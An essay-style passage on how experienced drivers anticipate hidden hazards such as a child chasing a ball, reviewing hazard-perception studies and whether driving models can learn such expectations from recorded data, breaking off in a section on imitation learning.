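# Anticipating other road users' intentions: what human drivers know and whether models can learn it from driving data

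## What a driver infers from a ball in the road

Hazard anticipation is the driving skill of inferring a likely danger early enough to act before it appears. Instructors teach it, several countries test it before granting a licence, and psychologists have measured it in novice and experienced drivers. The standard example is a ball that rolls into the road from behind a parked car. An experienced driver slows down at once because a child may follow it, even though no child is visible yet. Driverless cars need an equivalent ability, and it is an open question where they could get it. A model might learn it from recordings of ordinary driving, or it might need knowledge from outside driving, most obviously from the enormous amount that people have written about children, balls and streets. The question matters in practice because driverless taxis already operate on streets where children walk,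 and one struck a child in 2026.

A driving examiner tells a version of the story in Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* (2021), a page on the official British site for learner drivers. The examiner, then an instructor, was taking a pupil through a housing estate when a ball bounced across the road from a garden on the left. The instructor suggested taking care because a child would probably follow, and a boy promptly ran out of a driveway. The pupil took this calmly, but was amazed when the instructor warned that the boy would run back and he did, directly in front of the car.

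The warning that the boy would run back is the more instructive of the two predictions. The instructor based it on what the boy wanted, which was to return to his game with the ball. The boy was by then in plain view and had already crossed, so a driver who only extended his path would have assumed he was gone. An intention is what a road user is trying to do, as distinct from the path they then take. The examiner attributes the ability to predict this way to many years of adding to a mental list of "things that will probably happen", not to a special gift. Novice drivers often miss cues like these.

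### From the ball to the child

The inference feels instantaneous, but it has several steps. Somebody set the ball moving a moment ago, so somebody is close by. Most people who play with balls beside a residential street are children, and a child who has lost a ball wants it back and may run for it without looking. Since no child is in view, the child is probably behind the parked car that the ball came out from.

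Any of these steps can fail. The ball may have rolled downhill out of an empty garden, the player may be an adult, or the child may stop at the kerb as told. So the driver can infer only a probability that a child will run into the road, and estimating it requires knowledge about children.

In *Child Pedestrian Supervision/Guidance*, a study for the US road safety agency, Thackray and Dueker (1983) had observers in parked cars in five American cities watch 2,213 children playing beside the street. The children entered the street 2,119 times. They looked in neither direction in 90.4 per cent of these entries and looked properly in only 4.0 per cent. Among 6- to 11-year-olds, football, kickball, catch and baseball took up about 21 per cent of the time observed but accounted for about 44 per cent of the entries without an adequate look. The researchers also sorted police accident reports by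 what the child had been doing, and "retrieving ball or object" was common enough to need its own category.

The study is a limited guide to stray balls because three quarters of the observation days were spent in neighbourhoods with high accident rates, and many entries came from children rejoining a game already under way in the road, where a driver could see the other players. But the general pattern has held up since. Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, examined US crashes from 2016 to 2020 and found that 43 per cent of injured pedestrians under ten had darted out into the road, compared with 7 or 8 per cent of those aged 20 to 39. They mention running after a toy or a ball as one of the reasons.

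Children get into accidents partly because their perceptual judgment and motor skills are still developing, not only because they are careless. The University of Iowa's *New research shows perceptual judgment, motor skills not fully developed* describes a simulated road-crossing task in which six-year-olds had accidents in as many as 8 per cent of crossings and only the 14-year-olds had none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Kids and Traffic* reports work in London showing that children's attention and peripheral vision develop slowly, so a child may fail to notice a car that an adult would see.

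Three terms will recur. The ball is a precursor, a visible cue that an unseen hazard is likely. The child behind the parked car is a hidden hazard, a danger that a driver can't yet see but can infer from the scene. The driver's expectation about that child is a prior, which is what a driver or model expects of a road user before that person's movement gives any evidence.

### Predicting without a person to watch

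Most research on predicting pedestrians starts later, once the person is already in view. Two University of Michigan engineers, Matthew Johnson-Roberson and Ram Vasudevan, explained this approach in a Retro Report video. Using footage of people walking, they trained software to predict a person's next steps from joint positions, shoulder direction and gaze, aiming to be accurate to within a couple of centimetres. But Johnson-Roberson's example of how people drive was a child playing with a ball near the street, who makes a driver more cautious before the child has made any move. Posture and gaze contribute little in that case, because the driver is relying on what children with balls tend to do.

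Researchers have since added more context to such predictions. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) explains that pedestrians keep adjusting to traffic and surroundings in ways that position data alone rarely reveal. The usual additions, according to *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), are detailed maps, the influence of other people and vehicles nearby, and the pedestrian's own goals or actions. All of this context applies to a pedestrian the sensors have already detected, so it doesn't help when only a ball is visible. Even a system that perfectly predicts the path of every pedestrian it detects would predict nothing from a ball in an empty street.

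The ball is not an unusual case. A parked ice cream van is also a precursor, even if it doesn't move. Under rule 206 in the Highway Code's *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, British drivers should go slowly past parked vehicles, "especially ice cream vans", because children are thinking about ice cream and may run into the road.

### How much the ball changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to put the inference into numbers. Take the odds that a child will enter the road ahead within the next three seconds, as they stood before the ball appeared. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a ball rolls out when a child is about to follow than when no child is:

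odds after the ball = odds before the ball × likelihood ratio

The figures that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for stray balls, but observations of children give a basis for the starting probability. Thackray and Dueker watched individual children for 387.9 hours and counted 2,009 street entries without an adequate look, which means a given child had about a 0.4 per cent chance of making one in any three seconds. Those children were already playing near the kerb. A driver who sees no child has to allow for the likelihood that none is there. If one stretch of street in forty hides a child at play, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 10,000.

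Suppose that a ball comes out first in one of every twenty cases in which a child is about to run into the road, but appears in only one of every 20,000 three-second intervals when no child is about to run out. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05 divided by 0.00005, or 1,000. Seeing the ball therefore raises the odds that a child is about to run out from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, which is a probability of about 9 per cent.

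Most of the uncertainty comes from the ratio. A ratio of 100 would give a probability of 1 per cent, while 10,000 would give 50 per cent, which is about what the examiner's "probably" requires. A torn paper bag blowing across the road has a ratio close to 1, since bags blow about whether or not children are near, so seeing one barely changes the odds. Camera systems are good at telling a ball from a bag, but a driver or a model still has to learn that the ratio is in the hundreds or thousands for a ball and not for a bag.

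A loose ball is also stronger evidence that a child is about to enter the street than a ball game alone, because it gives the child a reason to go immediately. Based on Thackray and Dueker's figures for 6- to 11-year-olds, a child in the middle of a ball game entered the street without looking adequately in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of three-second intervals.

A nine per cent chance that a child will run out is enough to justify slowing down, because the delay is so short. Dropping from 30 to 20 mph over fifty metres adds about two seconds. If, again for illustration, having slowed prevents a collision in one of every ten cases in which a child does run out, then it has a 0.9 per cent chance of preventing one each time a driver slows for a ball. (In the other nine cases the child stops short, or the driver would have avoided the collision anyway.) That amounts to about four minutes of delay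 for each collision prevented, and hitting a child is far worse than arriving four minutes late. If the probability of a child running out were only 1 per cent, the delay per collision prevented would be about half an hour, and slowing down would still clearly be worthwhile.

With no ball in sight, the same calculation gives some 56 hours of delay for each collision prevented. Many people would accept that delay too, which is roughly the argument for low speed limits on residential streets. But the figure shows why a driver cannot treat every scrap of litter as a ball. A single false alarm, a predicted hazard that the scene does not support, causes little delay, but the delay becomes large if it happens on every street.

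### What 1.5 seconds are worth

The gain from anticipating comes out of the stopping distance, which has two parts. The car first travels at full speed while the driver reacts, and then it brakes:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration under braking. Because the braking term squares the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

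The Highway Code table reproduced in the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) gives a stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with 9 metres for reacting and 14 for braking. The braking distance implies a deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared. The reacting distance is based on a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, which is optimistic. At the request of the road safety charity Brake, the research organisation TRL reviewed the evidence and put the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres at this speed.

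At 30 mph, a warning that comes 1.5 seconds sooner therefore gives the driver 20 more metres to stop, nearly the full official stopping distance. The table applies the formula to a child who runs out 20 metres ahead of the car.

| The driver, when the child appears | Distance covered before the brakes act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At 30 mph, surprised, reacts in 1.5 s | 20 m | Reaches the child at about 30 mph |
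| At 30 mph, surprised, reacts in 0.67 s | 9 m | Reaches the child at about 14 mph |
| At 30 mph, but began reacting to the ball 1.5 s earlier | 0 m | Stops after 14 m |
| Already down to 20 mph, reacts in 1.5 s | 13 m | Stops just short of 20 m |

The driver in the third row has no better reflexes than the one in the first, and differs only in reacting to the ball instead of waiting for the child. The last row shows that the driver doesn't have to brake hard for the ball. Easing off in time to be at 20 mph is enough if the driver's reactions are average or better.

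Rule 126, in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, requires drivers to travel at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance that looks clear. But a road can look clear for a hundred metres while a child stands a step away from it behind a van. To apply the rule there, the driver still needs a prior expectation that someone might step into the clear space.

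### How the ball became an argument about machines

The ball entered the debate on self-driving cars through *Self-driving cars*, a 2012 paper by the consultancy KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research that listed the shortcomings of sensor-based systems. It argued that people combine memory with what they see to anticipate what may happen, so they might expect a child to follow a ball into the road. It said, "Artificial intelligence cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking." An engineer from the car-parts maker Continental added that the algorithms would have to replace "over 16 years of human learning". The paper was optimistic about self-driving cars in general, and it used "yet" literally.

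Three years later, John Adams (2015) opened *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem* with the remark in order to disagree with it. Adams wrote that progress had already overtaken it, and that programming a car to expect the child was easy but the response was hard. If cars always brake for balls, Adams argued, children will make a game of throwing balls to stop them. This would also lower the likelihood ratio, because a ball in the road would be weaker evidence that a child is about to run out.

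However, Adams gave no example of a car that had done the easy part. Google's car project published a different kind of example that summer. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015) conceded that nobody could teach a car every possible situation, and described how a car with general abilities had coped with a skateboard pulled by a dog. The car recognised a person, tracked their movement and gave them room. This was an impressive response, but the car could see the person and did not have to infer that someone was there.

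In *How Do You Teach a Car That a Snowman Won't Walk Across the Road?* (2019), an essay for the magazine Aeon, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell returned to the ball as an example of common sense, the general knowledge about objects, animals and people that lets drivers handle situations they were never trained for. AI at the time seemed to lack this knowledge, and Mitchell doubted that more training data or more explicit rules would supply it. She wrote that attempts to write common sense down for machines faced a "possibly fatal obstacle", because people have never put much of what they know into words.

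The 2012 paper and the 2019 essay both made claims about the systems of their time, and neither reported a test in which a car encountered a ball. They are evidence of what informed people expected, but they do not show what models trained since then can do. Mitchell's question about sources still matters a great deal, because the missing knowledge could be absent from the training data or merely hard to extract from it.

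### Where a model could get the expectation

Driving data consist of video and other sensor readings recorded from vehicles, along with each car's speed and what its driver did. A model that learns from them is usually a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives a few seconds of a recording and predicts, for example, where each pedestrian will be two seconds later or how hard the driver will brake. A procedure compares the prediction with what happened next in the recording and changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the predictions become good, at least for situations like those in the recordings.

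A network could learn the significance of a ball in the road without being told, if its training recordings show children following balls or drivers lifting off the accelerator when a ball appears. But these events may be too rare to learn from, and a network that did learn to slow down may have learned only to brake for round objects, without learning anything about children.

Text pretraining means training a model to predict the next word in large amounts of writing, usually with images, before it sees any driving task. If a text describes a ball bouncing into a road, it helps the model to have learned that a child often comes next. People have written this inference down many times. DrivingTests.co.nz's *You are driving past a line of parked cars* is a multiple-choice question about this situation for learner drivers in New Zealand. The correct answer is to slow down and be ready to stop,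 because a child might run after the ball.

Mitchell's obstacle may apply to common sense in general, but it does not apply to the ball, because that inference is already in print, including in the essay itself. The example's fame also makes it a poor test. A model that predicts a child after a ball may have learned how children behave, or only that the two words often appear together. Distinguishing these explanations requires a novel-precursor test, which uses a cue that has the same meaning but is absent from the training data, such as an empty pushchair rolling into the road.

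Vision-language models (VLMs) bring text pretraining to driving. They are pretrained on images and text and answer questions about pictures or video. One part of a VLM converts an image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. PR-Reasoner, the VLM in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), takes a written prompt and five frames from a car's forward view, ending before the hazard is visible. It outputs a short text that describes the scene, identifies the visible precursor and the risk that follows from it, and gives a suggestion to the driver and a command that an automated driving system could carry out.

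PR-Reasoner was also trained on examples that spell out this chain. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on examples of one task, is another way for a model to acquire this knowledge. More directly, developers can write what they know into the prompt, so that the model only has to apply it. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) does this with instructions that tell a VLM to infer future motion from speed, heading, turn signals and brake lights, and to keep clear of places it cannot see into, such as the space behind parked cars.

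A car that slows for a ball could have learned to do so from recordings of driving, from pretraining on text and images, or from examples and instructions that people wrote for the purpose. Someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell which. But cars that learned from different sources would respond differently to a pushchair, or to some other cue that nobody thought to record or write down. Which of these sources can supply the prior knowledge that human drivers use?

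## Experiments on how human drivers anticipate hazards

Experienced drivers can anticipate hazards, as a driverless car must, so how they learned to do it is evidence about how a machine might. Psychologists have studied this skill since the 1960s, mostly by comparing experienced drivers with novices. More than 45 per cent of novices' crashes result from a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard, according to research cited in *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a trial of a programme for parents who teach teenagers to drive. This failure is probably not due to ignorance. Seventeen-year-olds know that a child may run after a ball, yet novice drivers often don't look for the child, or don't slow down.

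### Buttons, blackouts, eye movements and simulators

In the most common test, people watch clips from the driver's seat and press a button when they see a hazard developing. Britain added a version to its driving theory test in November 2002, according to TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*. Candidates score between one and five points for a click inside a scoring window, with more for an earlier click, and nothing for a click before the window opens. The official guidance, which Crundall (2016) quotes in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, gives the example of a parked car. The car becomes a developing hazard when its indicator starts to flash, so a click at the first sight of the car scores nothing. Whether a click at a rolling ball would score depends on when the designers set the window to open.

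Click times are also hard to interpret. They depend on when the viewer notices something, how dangerous a scene has to look before that person will click, and how much confirmation they wait for. The British test does not check what the viewer was clicking at, so somebody who clicks at a harmless cyclist at the right moment can get full marks for a pedestrian they never saw.

Crundall used a hazard prediction test, in which the film cuts to black just before the hazard happens and the viewer says what the hazard was, where it was and what would have happened next. Viewers don't have to judge whether a scene is dangerous enough to click, as they would in a test that asks them to click when they see a hazard, and their answers show what they had in mind. Because the cut hints that something was about to happen, Crundall also included clips in which nothing was about to happen. A correct answer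 still doesn't show that the viewer would have slowed down.

Eye tracking can detect that a driver is anticipating a hazard before the hazard appears. A driver who glances at the front edge of a parked lorry may be checking for a person who is not yet visible. Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) recorded where drivers of different ages looked in a simulator, and treated a glance at the relevant place as a sign that the driver had picked up the information there. They expected young novices to recognise the risks least often, and the differences in scanning were consistent with this. But a glance doesn't show how the driver interpreted what they saw, and people can notice things without looking directly at them.

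Simulators can also record whether a driver slows down. Malone and Brünken (2021), in *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness*, analysed data from 77 drivers in six scenarios. Each scenario had a precursor to the hazard that was visible from about 50 metres, and the simulator logged drivers' speed at four points on the approach. In one scenario, drivers went down a street densely lined with parked cars, and one of the cars pulled out.

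The playground in *Knowing me, knowing you* (Biebl, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) is the setting closest to the ball. In a simulator, 16 participants drove past a playground, a bus stop, a zebra crossing and a plain stretch of road, sometimes with a cyclist crossing in front of them and sometimes without. Comparing the plain road with the other settings isolates the effect of the precursor. The eight participants who had lost part of their field of vision made less use of the precursors than the eight with normal sight. Because the groups were small and the hazard was a cyclist instead of a child, the experiment is more useful as a model of how to test the ball than as evidence about it. As in all simulator studies, the participants also knew that nobody could get hurt, which limits the evidence further.

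### How large the advantage of experience is

Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, gave a button-press test to drivers in the Chinese city of Dalian. The hazard was visible throughout in 12 of the clips, including one in which a child ran into the lane, and hidden at first in another 12. Castro, Muela and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving*, showed 60 clips to 79 people in Granada. Only 35 of them were in the novice and experienced driver groups, and the others were cyclists and pedestrians.

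| Experiment | Novice and experienced drivers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crundall, first experiment | 15 and 15 | Points for predicting the hazard | 54.1% against 77.8% |
| Crundall, second experiment | 21 and 21 | Points for predicting the hazard | 69.5% against 79.9% |
| Sun and Hua | 40 and 35 | Time to click | Experienced drivers faster |
| Castro and colleagues | 13 and 22 | Mean score for choosing what happens next | 2.64 against 2.51, no significant difference reported |
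| Malone and Brünken | 36 and 41 | Slowing on the approach | Both groups from about 61 to 49 km/h |

In the first experiment, the gap between the groups was 2.5 times the typical spread of scores within them. This measure is called Cohen's d, and a value of 0.8 already counts as large. The result is surprising because everyone in the experiment was an undergraduate, and the experienced drivers had held a licence for only about a year and a half longer than the novices. The second experiment had more participants and a wider gap in experience, and its figures give a d of about 1.0, which is still large but more believable.

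Experienced drivers also scored higher in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, which compared 47 of them with 54 novices. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, participants did a button-press test inside a brain scanner. Novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond, while experienced drivers took 1.32. A car at 30 mph travels about 30 metres in those extra 2.26 seconds. However, some of the delay may be because novices hesitated to press the button, not because they saw the hazard later.

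The two null results can't easily be dismissed, but the studies' designs may explain them. One study had only 13 novices, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Malone and Brünken tested more people, but their experienced drivers averaged about 25 years old and needed only two years with a licence and 7,000 kilometres of driving to qualify. They also put every precursor near the middle of the view, so participants didn't have to search for it.

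How well a test separates novices from experienced drivers also depends on its clips. *A predictive hazard perception paradigm* describes a Norwegian test that failed to separate the two groups overall, although some of its clips did. In Crundall's third experiment, less obvious precursors separated the groups better. Similarly, Kahana-Levy and colleagues (2019) report that experienced drivers anticipate hazards much sooner than novices when the precursor is only indirectly related to the hazard, as when a parked car conceals a pedestrian. One would expect this pattern if experience mainly improved the ability to infer what is out of sight.

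Sun and Hua's results don't fit the idea that experience matters more for hidden hazards than for visible ones. Experience accounted for about 33 per cent of the variation in response times to visible hazards and 22 per cent for hidden ones. However, they measured response times from when the hazard first became detectable, so the test may have missed any advantage that experienced drivers had gained by then. Their experienced drivers were also 16 years older on average, and age could explain part of either figure.

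Most of these tests also measure something later than the driver's response to a ball. In his second experiment, Crundall cut the same clips at three points. Viewers earned 88.1 per cent of the points when the film ran until just before the hazard, 79.1 per cent when it stopped about 0.8 seconds sooner, and 56.9 per cent when it stopped about 1.25 seconds sooner, as the precursor came into view. Much of the information they used therefore came in the last second or so. In his example clip, the precursor is the head of a pedestrian who then steps into the road. A viewer who waits for that movement is reading the pedestrian's intention rather than relying on a prior. The earliest cut comes closest to testing a prior, and experienced drivers kept their advantage there, but it was no larger than at the later cuts.

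### Crashes and training

The British hazard perception test reduced drivers' crash rate by an estimated 11.3 per cent in the year after they took it, according to a 2016 review by the psychologist Mark Horswill, quoted by Castro and colleagues. The estimate excludes low-speed crashes and those off public roads. Scores on one hazard perception test also predicted how often drivers braked heavily in everyday traffic. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* later used clips from that test.

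An 11.3 per cent reduction is useful, but it does not show that the test identifies good anticipators. The test may keep weak candidates off the road for longer or simply make everyone practise. The reduction is also small compared with the effect of time on the road. O'Neal and colleagues cite a 40 per cent fall in teenagers' crashes after 18 months of driving, while Malone and Brünken cite research in which the risk after two years of regular driving was a tenth of the initial risk. These two figures differ widely, and both include the effects of growing older and of everything else a new driver learns.

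In the second half of their experiment, Castro and colleagues gave people short training by telling them how they had done after each clip and then showing them what happened next. The average prediction score rose from 2.00 to 2.84, but the researchers acknowledge that practice alone could have produced the gain, since nobody took the second half without the training.

Higher scores may not mean that people predict better. Sun and Hua describe an experiment in which trained novices responded to hazards faster than untrained ones because the untrained novices needed more evidence before calling a scene hazardous. Responding sooner may well make drivers safer, but it doesn't necessarily mean they have learned to predict, for example, what is likely to come out from behind a van.

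Evidence that training changes driving is weaker. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A simulator based evaluation of two hazard anticipation training programs* tested novice drivers before and after computer-based courses and compared them with an untrained group. It found few significant differences in where the novices directed their attention or how they drove.

### What children do

A driver's prior expectations about children help only as far as they match how children behave. Young children often enter the street without looking and can misjudge the traffic when they do look, so a driver cannot rely on a child to prevent a collision, especially when neither can see the other.

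Experiments with young cyclists suggest that difficulty predicting hidden hazards persists well into adolescence. In *Effects of Hazard Types on Hazard Perception and Decision-Making Among Adolescent Bicyclists*, Guo, Xu and Sun (2026) gave a prediction test to 115 pupils aged 13 to 16 who regularly cycled. In some clips the hazard was a visible road user. In others a stationary object completely hid the road user, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus. The pupils were worse at predicting the hidden hazards. Older pupils were better than younger ones at predicting what visible road users would do, but no better when the road user was hidden.

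The oldest pupils chose to brake or change lane more often at hidden hazards, even though they could predict them no better than the youngest. They may have learned to be careful near a stopped bus without being able to say what might come out. The pupils were cyclists watching films on a tablet, so the results don't show how often small children on foot run into the road after a ball. But they do suggest that a teenager who judges gaps well when the cars are visible can still fail to expect a hidden car.

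Drivers also have little chance to learn from children's behaviour, because dangerous moments are common for children but any one driver rarely sees them. On Thackray and Dueker's figures, a driver who takes three seconds to pass a child playing near the kerb would do so well over 200 times for each time the child entered the street without looking adequately. In safer neighbourhoods the number is probably higher. A driver who never slows for children will nearly always pass them without incident. If experienced drivers expect a child to follow a ball into the street, they are very unlikely to have learned this from seeing it happen.

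### Knowing without anticipating

Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues (2021), in *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, measured knowledge and anticipation in the same people. Sixty learners and 60 experienced drivers answered 11 questions on the rules of the road and took either a button test or a prediction test with ten animated hazards. The groups had similar scores on the rules, probably because the learners had been revising and the experienced drivers had forgotten some of them. The experienced drivers did considerably better on both hazard tests. This shows that learners can know the rules as well as experienced drivers and still be much worse at anticipating hazards, although knowing the rules is different from knowing how other road users, such as children, behave.

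One explanation is that novices have the relevant knowledge but don't think of it in time. The best evidence comes from experiments, cited by Crundall, in which experienced drivers beat novices on the prediction test when the screen went black, but not when the last frame stayed visible. Given time to search a still picture, novices apparently found the clues and drew the right conclusions. Malone and Brünken's null result fits this explanation, since their novices slowed as much as other participants for precursors in the middle of the view. Earlier work by Crundall also fits, since learners were less likely than experienced drivers to look at precursors, and usually slower to do so.

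Drivers also respond to warnings about hazards they cannot yet see. In *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*, Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023) flashed a warning on a simulated phone before a car approached on the wrong side of the road. The 36 drivers slowed after the warning, before the car appeared. Because they had been warned, the experiment does not show whether they could have anticipated the hazard from the street alone.

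Anticipating a hazard takes more than looking in the right place. In *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences*, viewers first said whether a clip contained a hazard and then chose one of four possible outcomes. Novices chose poorly even when they had correctly said that there was a hazard. Some may have guessed that there was one, or had a different hazard in mind, but others probably sensed a hazard without working out what kind.

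Another explanation is that steering, changing gear and staying in lane take up the attention that a novice needs for anticipation. This must be part of the problem on the road, but it cannot be all of it, because novices also do worse when they only watch a film. A more careful version is that prediction itself takes novices more effort. In Crundall's first experiment, novices lost more accuracy than experienced drivers in the longest clips, which averaged 44 seconds, although the statistical evidence was marginal.

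But anticipating hazards takes effort even for experienced drivers. Crundall describes a study in which people took a button test while making up random sequences of letters. The extra task slowed the experienced drivers more than the novices, to about the novices' level. If recognising a hazard had become a reflex, the extra task should have made little difference. Crundall suggests that judging and responding to a hazard may require the effort, rather than predicting it. This would reconcile the two experiments, but neither tested it directly.

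The remaining explanation is that novices see what might happen but rate it as less dangerous than experienced drivers do. Sun and Hua found some support for this. Experienced drivers gave the hazards higher risk ratings, and higher ratings of hidden hazards went with faster responses among experienced drivers but not among novices. However, ratings accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in response times to hidden hazards, compared with 18 per cent for driving experience. Castro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which novices rated traffic situations as more dangerous than experienced drivers did. And low risk ratings cannot explain why novices fail to say what happens next, since that question isn't about how dangerous the scene is.

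Risk ratings probably matter more for drivers who foresee a hazard, such as a child, but don't slow down. *Risky Decision-Making and Hazard Prediction are Negatively Related* (2021) tested 169 young people in Spain and found that those who were worse at predicting hazards also tended to make riskier decisions. Hazard prediction and decision-making were still distinct enough to need separate tests.

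The first explanation accounts for the most evidence. Novices know that a child may follow a ball into the road, but when a ball appears at the edge of a busy scene, they don't reliably think of this within the second or so that matters. This suggests that drivers can learn from reading or their own childhood that children chase balls, while practice can teach them where to look and which of the many things in view need more attention.

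Theeuwes (2021), in *Self-explaining roads*, describes how practice could teach drivers where to look. People learn regularities in what they see without trying to, often without noticing, and these regularities then guide their attention. When experienced drivers searched films of junctions for a traffic sign, they looked first where such signs usually stand. A driver who has learned in this way to watch the gaps between parked cars should be more likely to notice a ball coming out of one, even if they have never seen a child follow.

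Ordinary driving lessons may not teach much of this skill. O'Neal and colleagues report that parents who teach teenagers to drive mostly talk about handling the car and finding the way, and tend to give these instructions after the learner makes a mistake. Yet experienced drivers can describe at least part of their skill when asked. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) stopped driving films and asked ten licensed drivers what could happen next. To make their predictions, the drivers drew on past experience and on cues as slight as a turned head.

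A model pretrained on text might resemble a novice driver, able to answer a question about a ball in the street but not to brake for one. Training only on driving might instead produce a model that scans the street well but hasn't learned why a ball matters. These are analogies with people, and a machine might not separate knowledge of hazards from driving skill in the same way.

### Where experienced drivers fail

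Experienced drivers learn where to expect traffic and look there, so they can miss a road user who comes from another direction. Theeuwes describes a field study in Finland, Sweden and Denmark in which a stunt cyclist repeatedly approached roundabouts from the right as unsuspecting drivers arrived. The drivers looked mainly to the left, where traffic usually comes from, whether or not any was coming. Many never turned their heads towards the cyclist, and those who didn't look right typically failed to give way.

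Theeuwes also cites an American study that recorded people's everyday driving. About 34 per cent of the drivers who crashed had not reacted beforehand. Theeuwes takes this as a sign that they never saw the danger, although some may have been distracted or had too little time to react.

Drivers find hidden pedestrians hard to anticipate even when they are paying attention. In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* (2022), Wei, Zhu and colleagues had 35 drivers in a simulator approach a crossing where a pedestrian stepped out from behind trees in the central reservation. About 94 per cent of them braked. But across the experiment, drivers braked later and were more likely to hit the hazard when it was hidden than when it was visible, and they anticipated pedestrians less well than they did cyclists or cars.

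Experienced drivers also missed about a fifth of the points in Crundall's tests, even though they were sitting still, looking at a screen and knew that most clips contained a hazard. A car that matched them would be far from perfect, so a comparison with real drivers is very different from one with a model of a consistently attentive driver, which Waymo has used. Drivers also hit people they could have seen. According to US government figures in *Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving*, something obscured the driver's view of the pedestrian in only 13 per cent of American pedestrian crashes between 2005 and 2009, and in 17 per cent of pedestrian deaths.

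## Arguments about what driving recordings can teach

Drivers know about children from experience outside driving, but a model trained only on driving data has to form all its expectations from the recordings. People who build and study these models disagree about whether the recordings contain enough information for that.

### How many balls a fleet would record

One worry is that the event is too rare to learn from. The illustrative figures used earlier for a residential street give a rough count. For any three seconds, they put the chance of a child running out at 1 in 10,000, with a ball coming first one time in twenty, and the chance of a ball with no child at 1 in 20,000. A car at 30 mph covers a mile in 40 three-second intervals. Suppose also that one in every hundred miles a fleet records is on a street like this at an hour when children are out. A hundred million miles of recordings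 would then contain:

balls followed by a child = 1,000,000 × 40 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 200

balls with no child = 1,000,000 × 40 × 1/20,000 = 2,000

For somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year, that means seeing a ball in the road every four or five years and a child chasing it once in fifty years, which sounds about right. But several of the assumptions are guesses, and the true number of children could easily be 20 or 2,000.

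At an average of 30 mph, a hundred million miles of driving is about four billion three-second clips, so two hundred examples of a child following a ball amount to only one clip in 20 million. A research dataset of 1,000 hours would probably contain none. Fatal collisions are far too rare to learn from. Safe Kids Worldwide (2025) counts 377 children killed as pedestrians in the United States in 2023, when Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is one death in more than eight billion miles, including deaths that didn't involve a ball.

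Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, worked out why rarity makes learning harder. Each training step changes the network by the average of what a batch of clips suggests. Suppose that ordinary clips have nothing to teach, so that their suggested changes average out to zero, but that each change is typically as large as one from a critical clip. If critical clips make up a share ρ of the data, then:

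variance of the average change ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary clips' changes set to zero

When ρ is one in 20 million, the noise from ordinary driving multiplies the variance by at least 20 million. If a procedure averages over 1,000 clips at a time, a child following a ball would appear in about one batch out of 20,000.

The result depends on its assumptions. Liu and Feng note that the assumption about size fits best early in training, before the network has learned ordinary driving. The assumption that ordinary clips teach nothing about the rare case is more doubtful. Recordings show many children walking to school, playing behind fences and running after each other, and a network might learn something from them that applies to the rare case of the ball.

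### Two rules that fit the same recordings

Suppose a fleet collected 2,200 clips of balls, and the drivers slowed down in most of them. A network trained on these clips could learn that children follow balls, or it could learn to brake for small, round, moving things. Both rules give the same answer for every clip, so they have the same training error, and the recordings give no reason to prefer the one about children.

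Which rule the network learns then depends on which is easier for it to represent. Roundness is a simple visual feature, whereas the other rule requires representing a person who isn't in the picture. Networks would therefore probably learn the roundness shortcut fairly often, although this is a guess and doesn't follow from the argument.

More data would narrow the choice. A clip of a driver ignoring a rolling orange counts against the rule about round things, and so does one of a driver slowing for a runaway scooter. But these clips are even rarer than clips of balls, and there are many possible rules to exclude. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave figures that suggest how many in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Thirty seconds of input from the car's cameras and other sensors come to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a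 network divides its input, while the output is just two numbers, for steering and acceleration. Elluswamy acknowledged that a network can find spurious correlations between the input and the output.

The car slows down for a ball in a residential street whichever rule the network has learned. The rules produce different behavior only when the cue changes, so a developer could drive a very long way without discovering the difference.

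### Copying the wrong cause

The simplest way to learn from drivers is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a network learns to predict what the driver did from what the driver saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can fail when the network has too much information.

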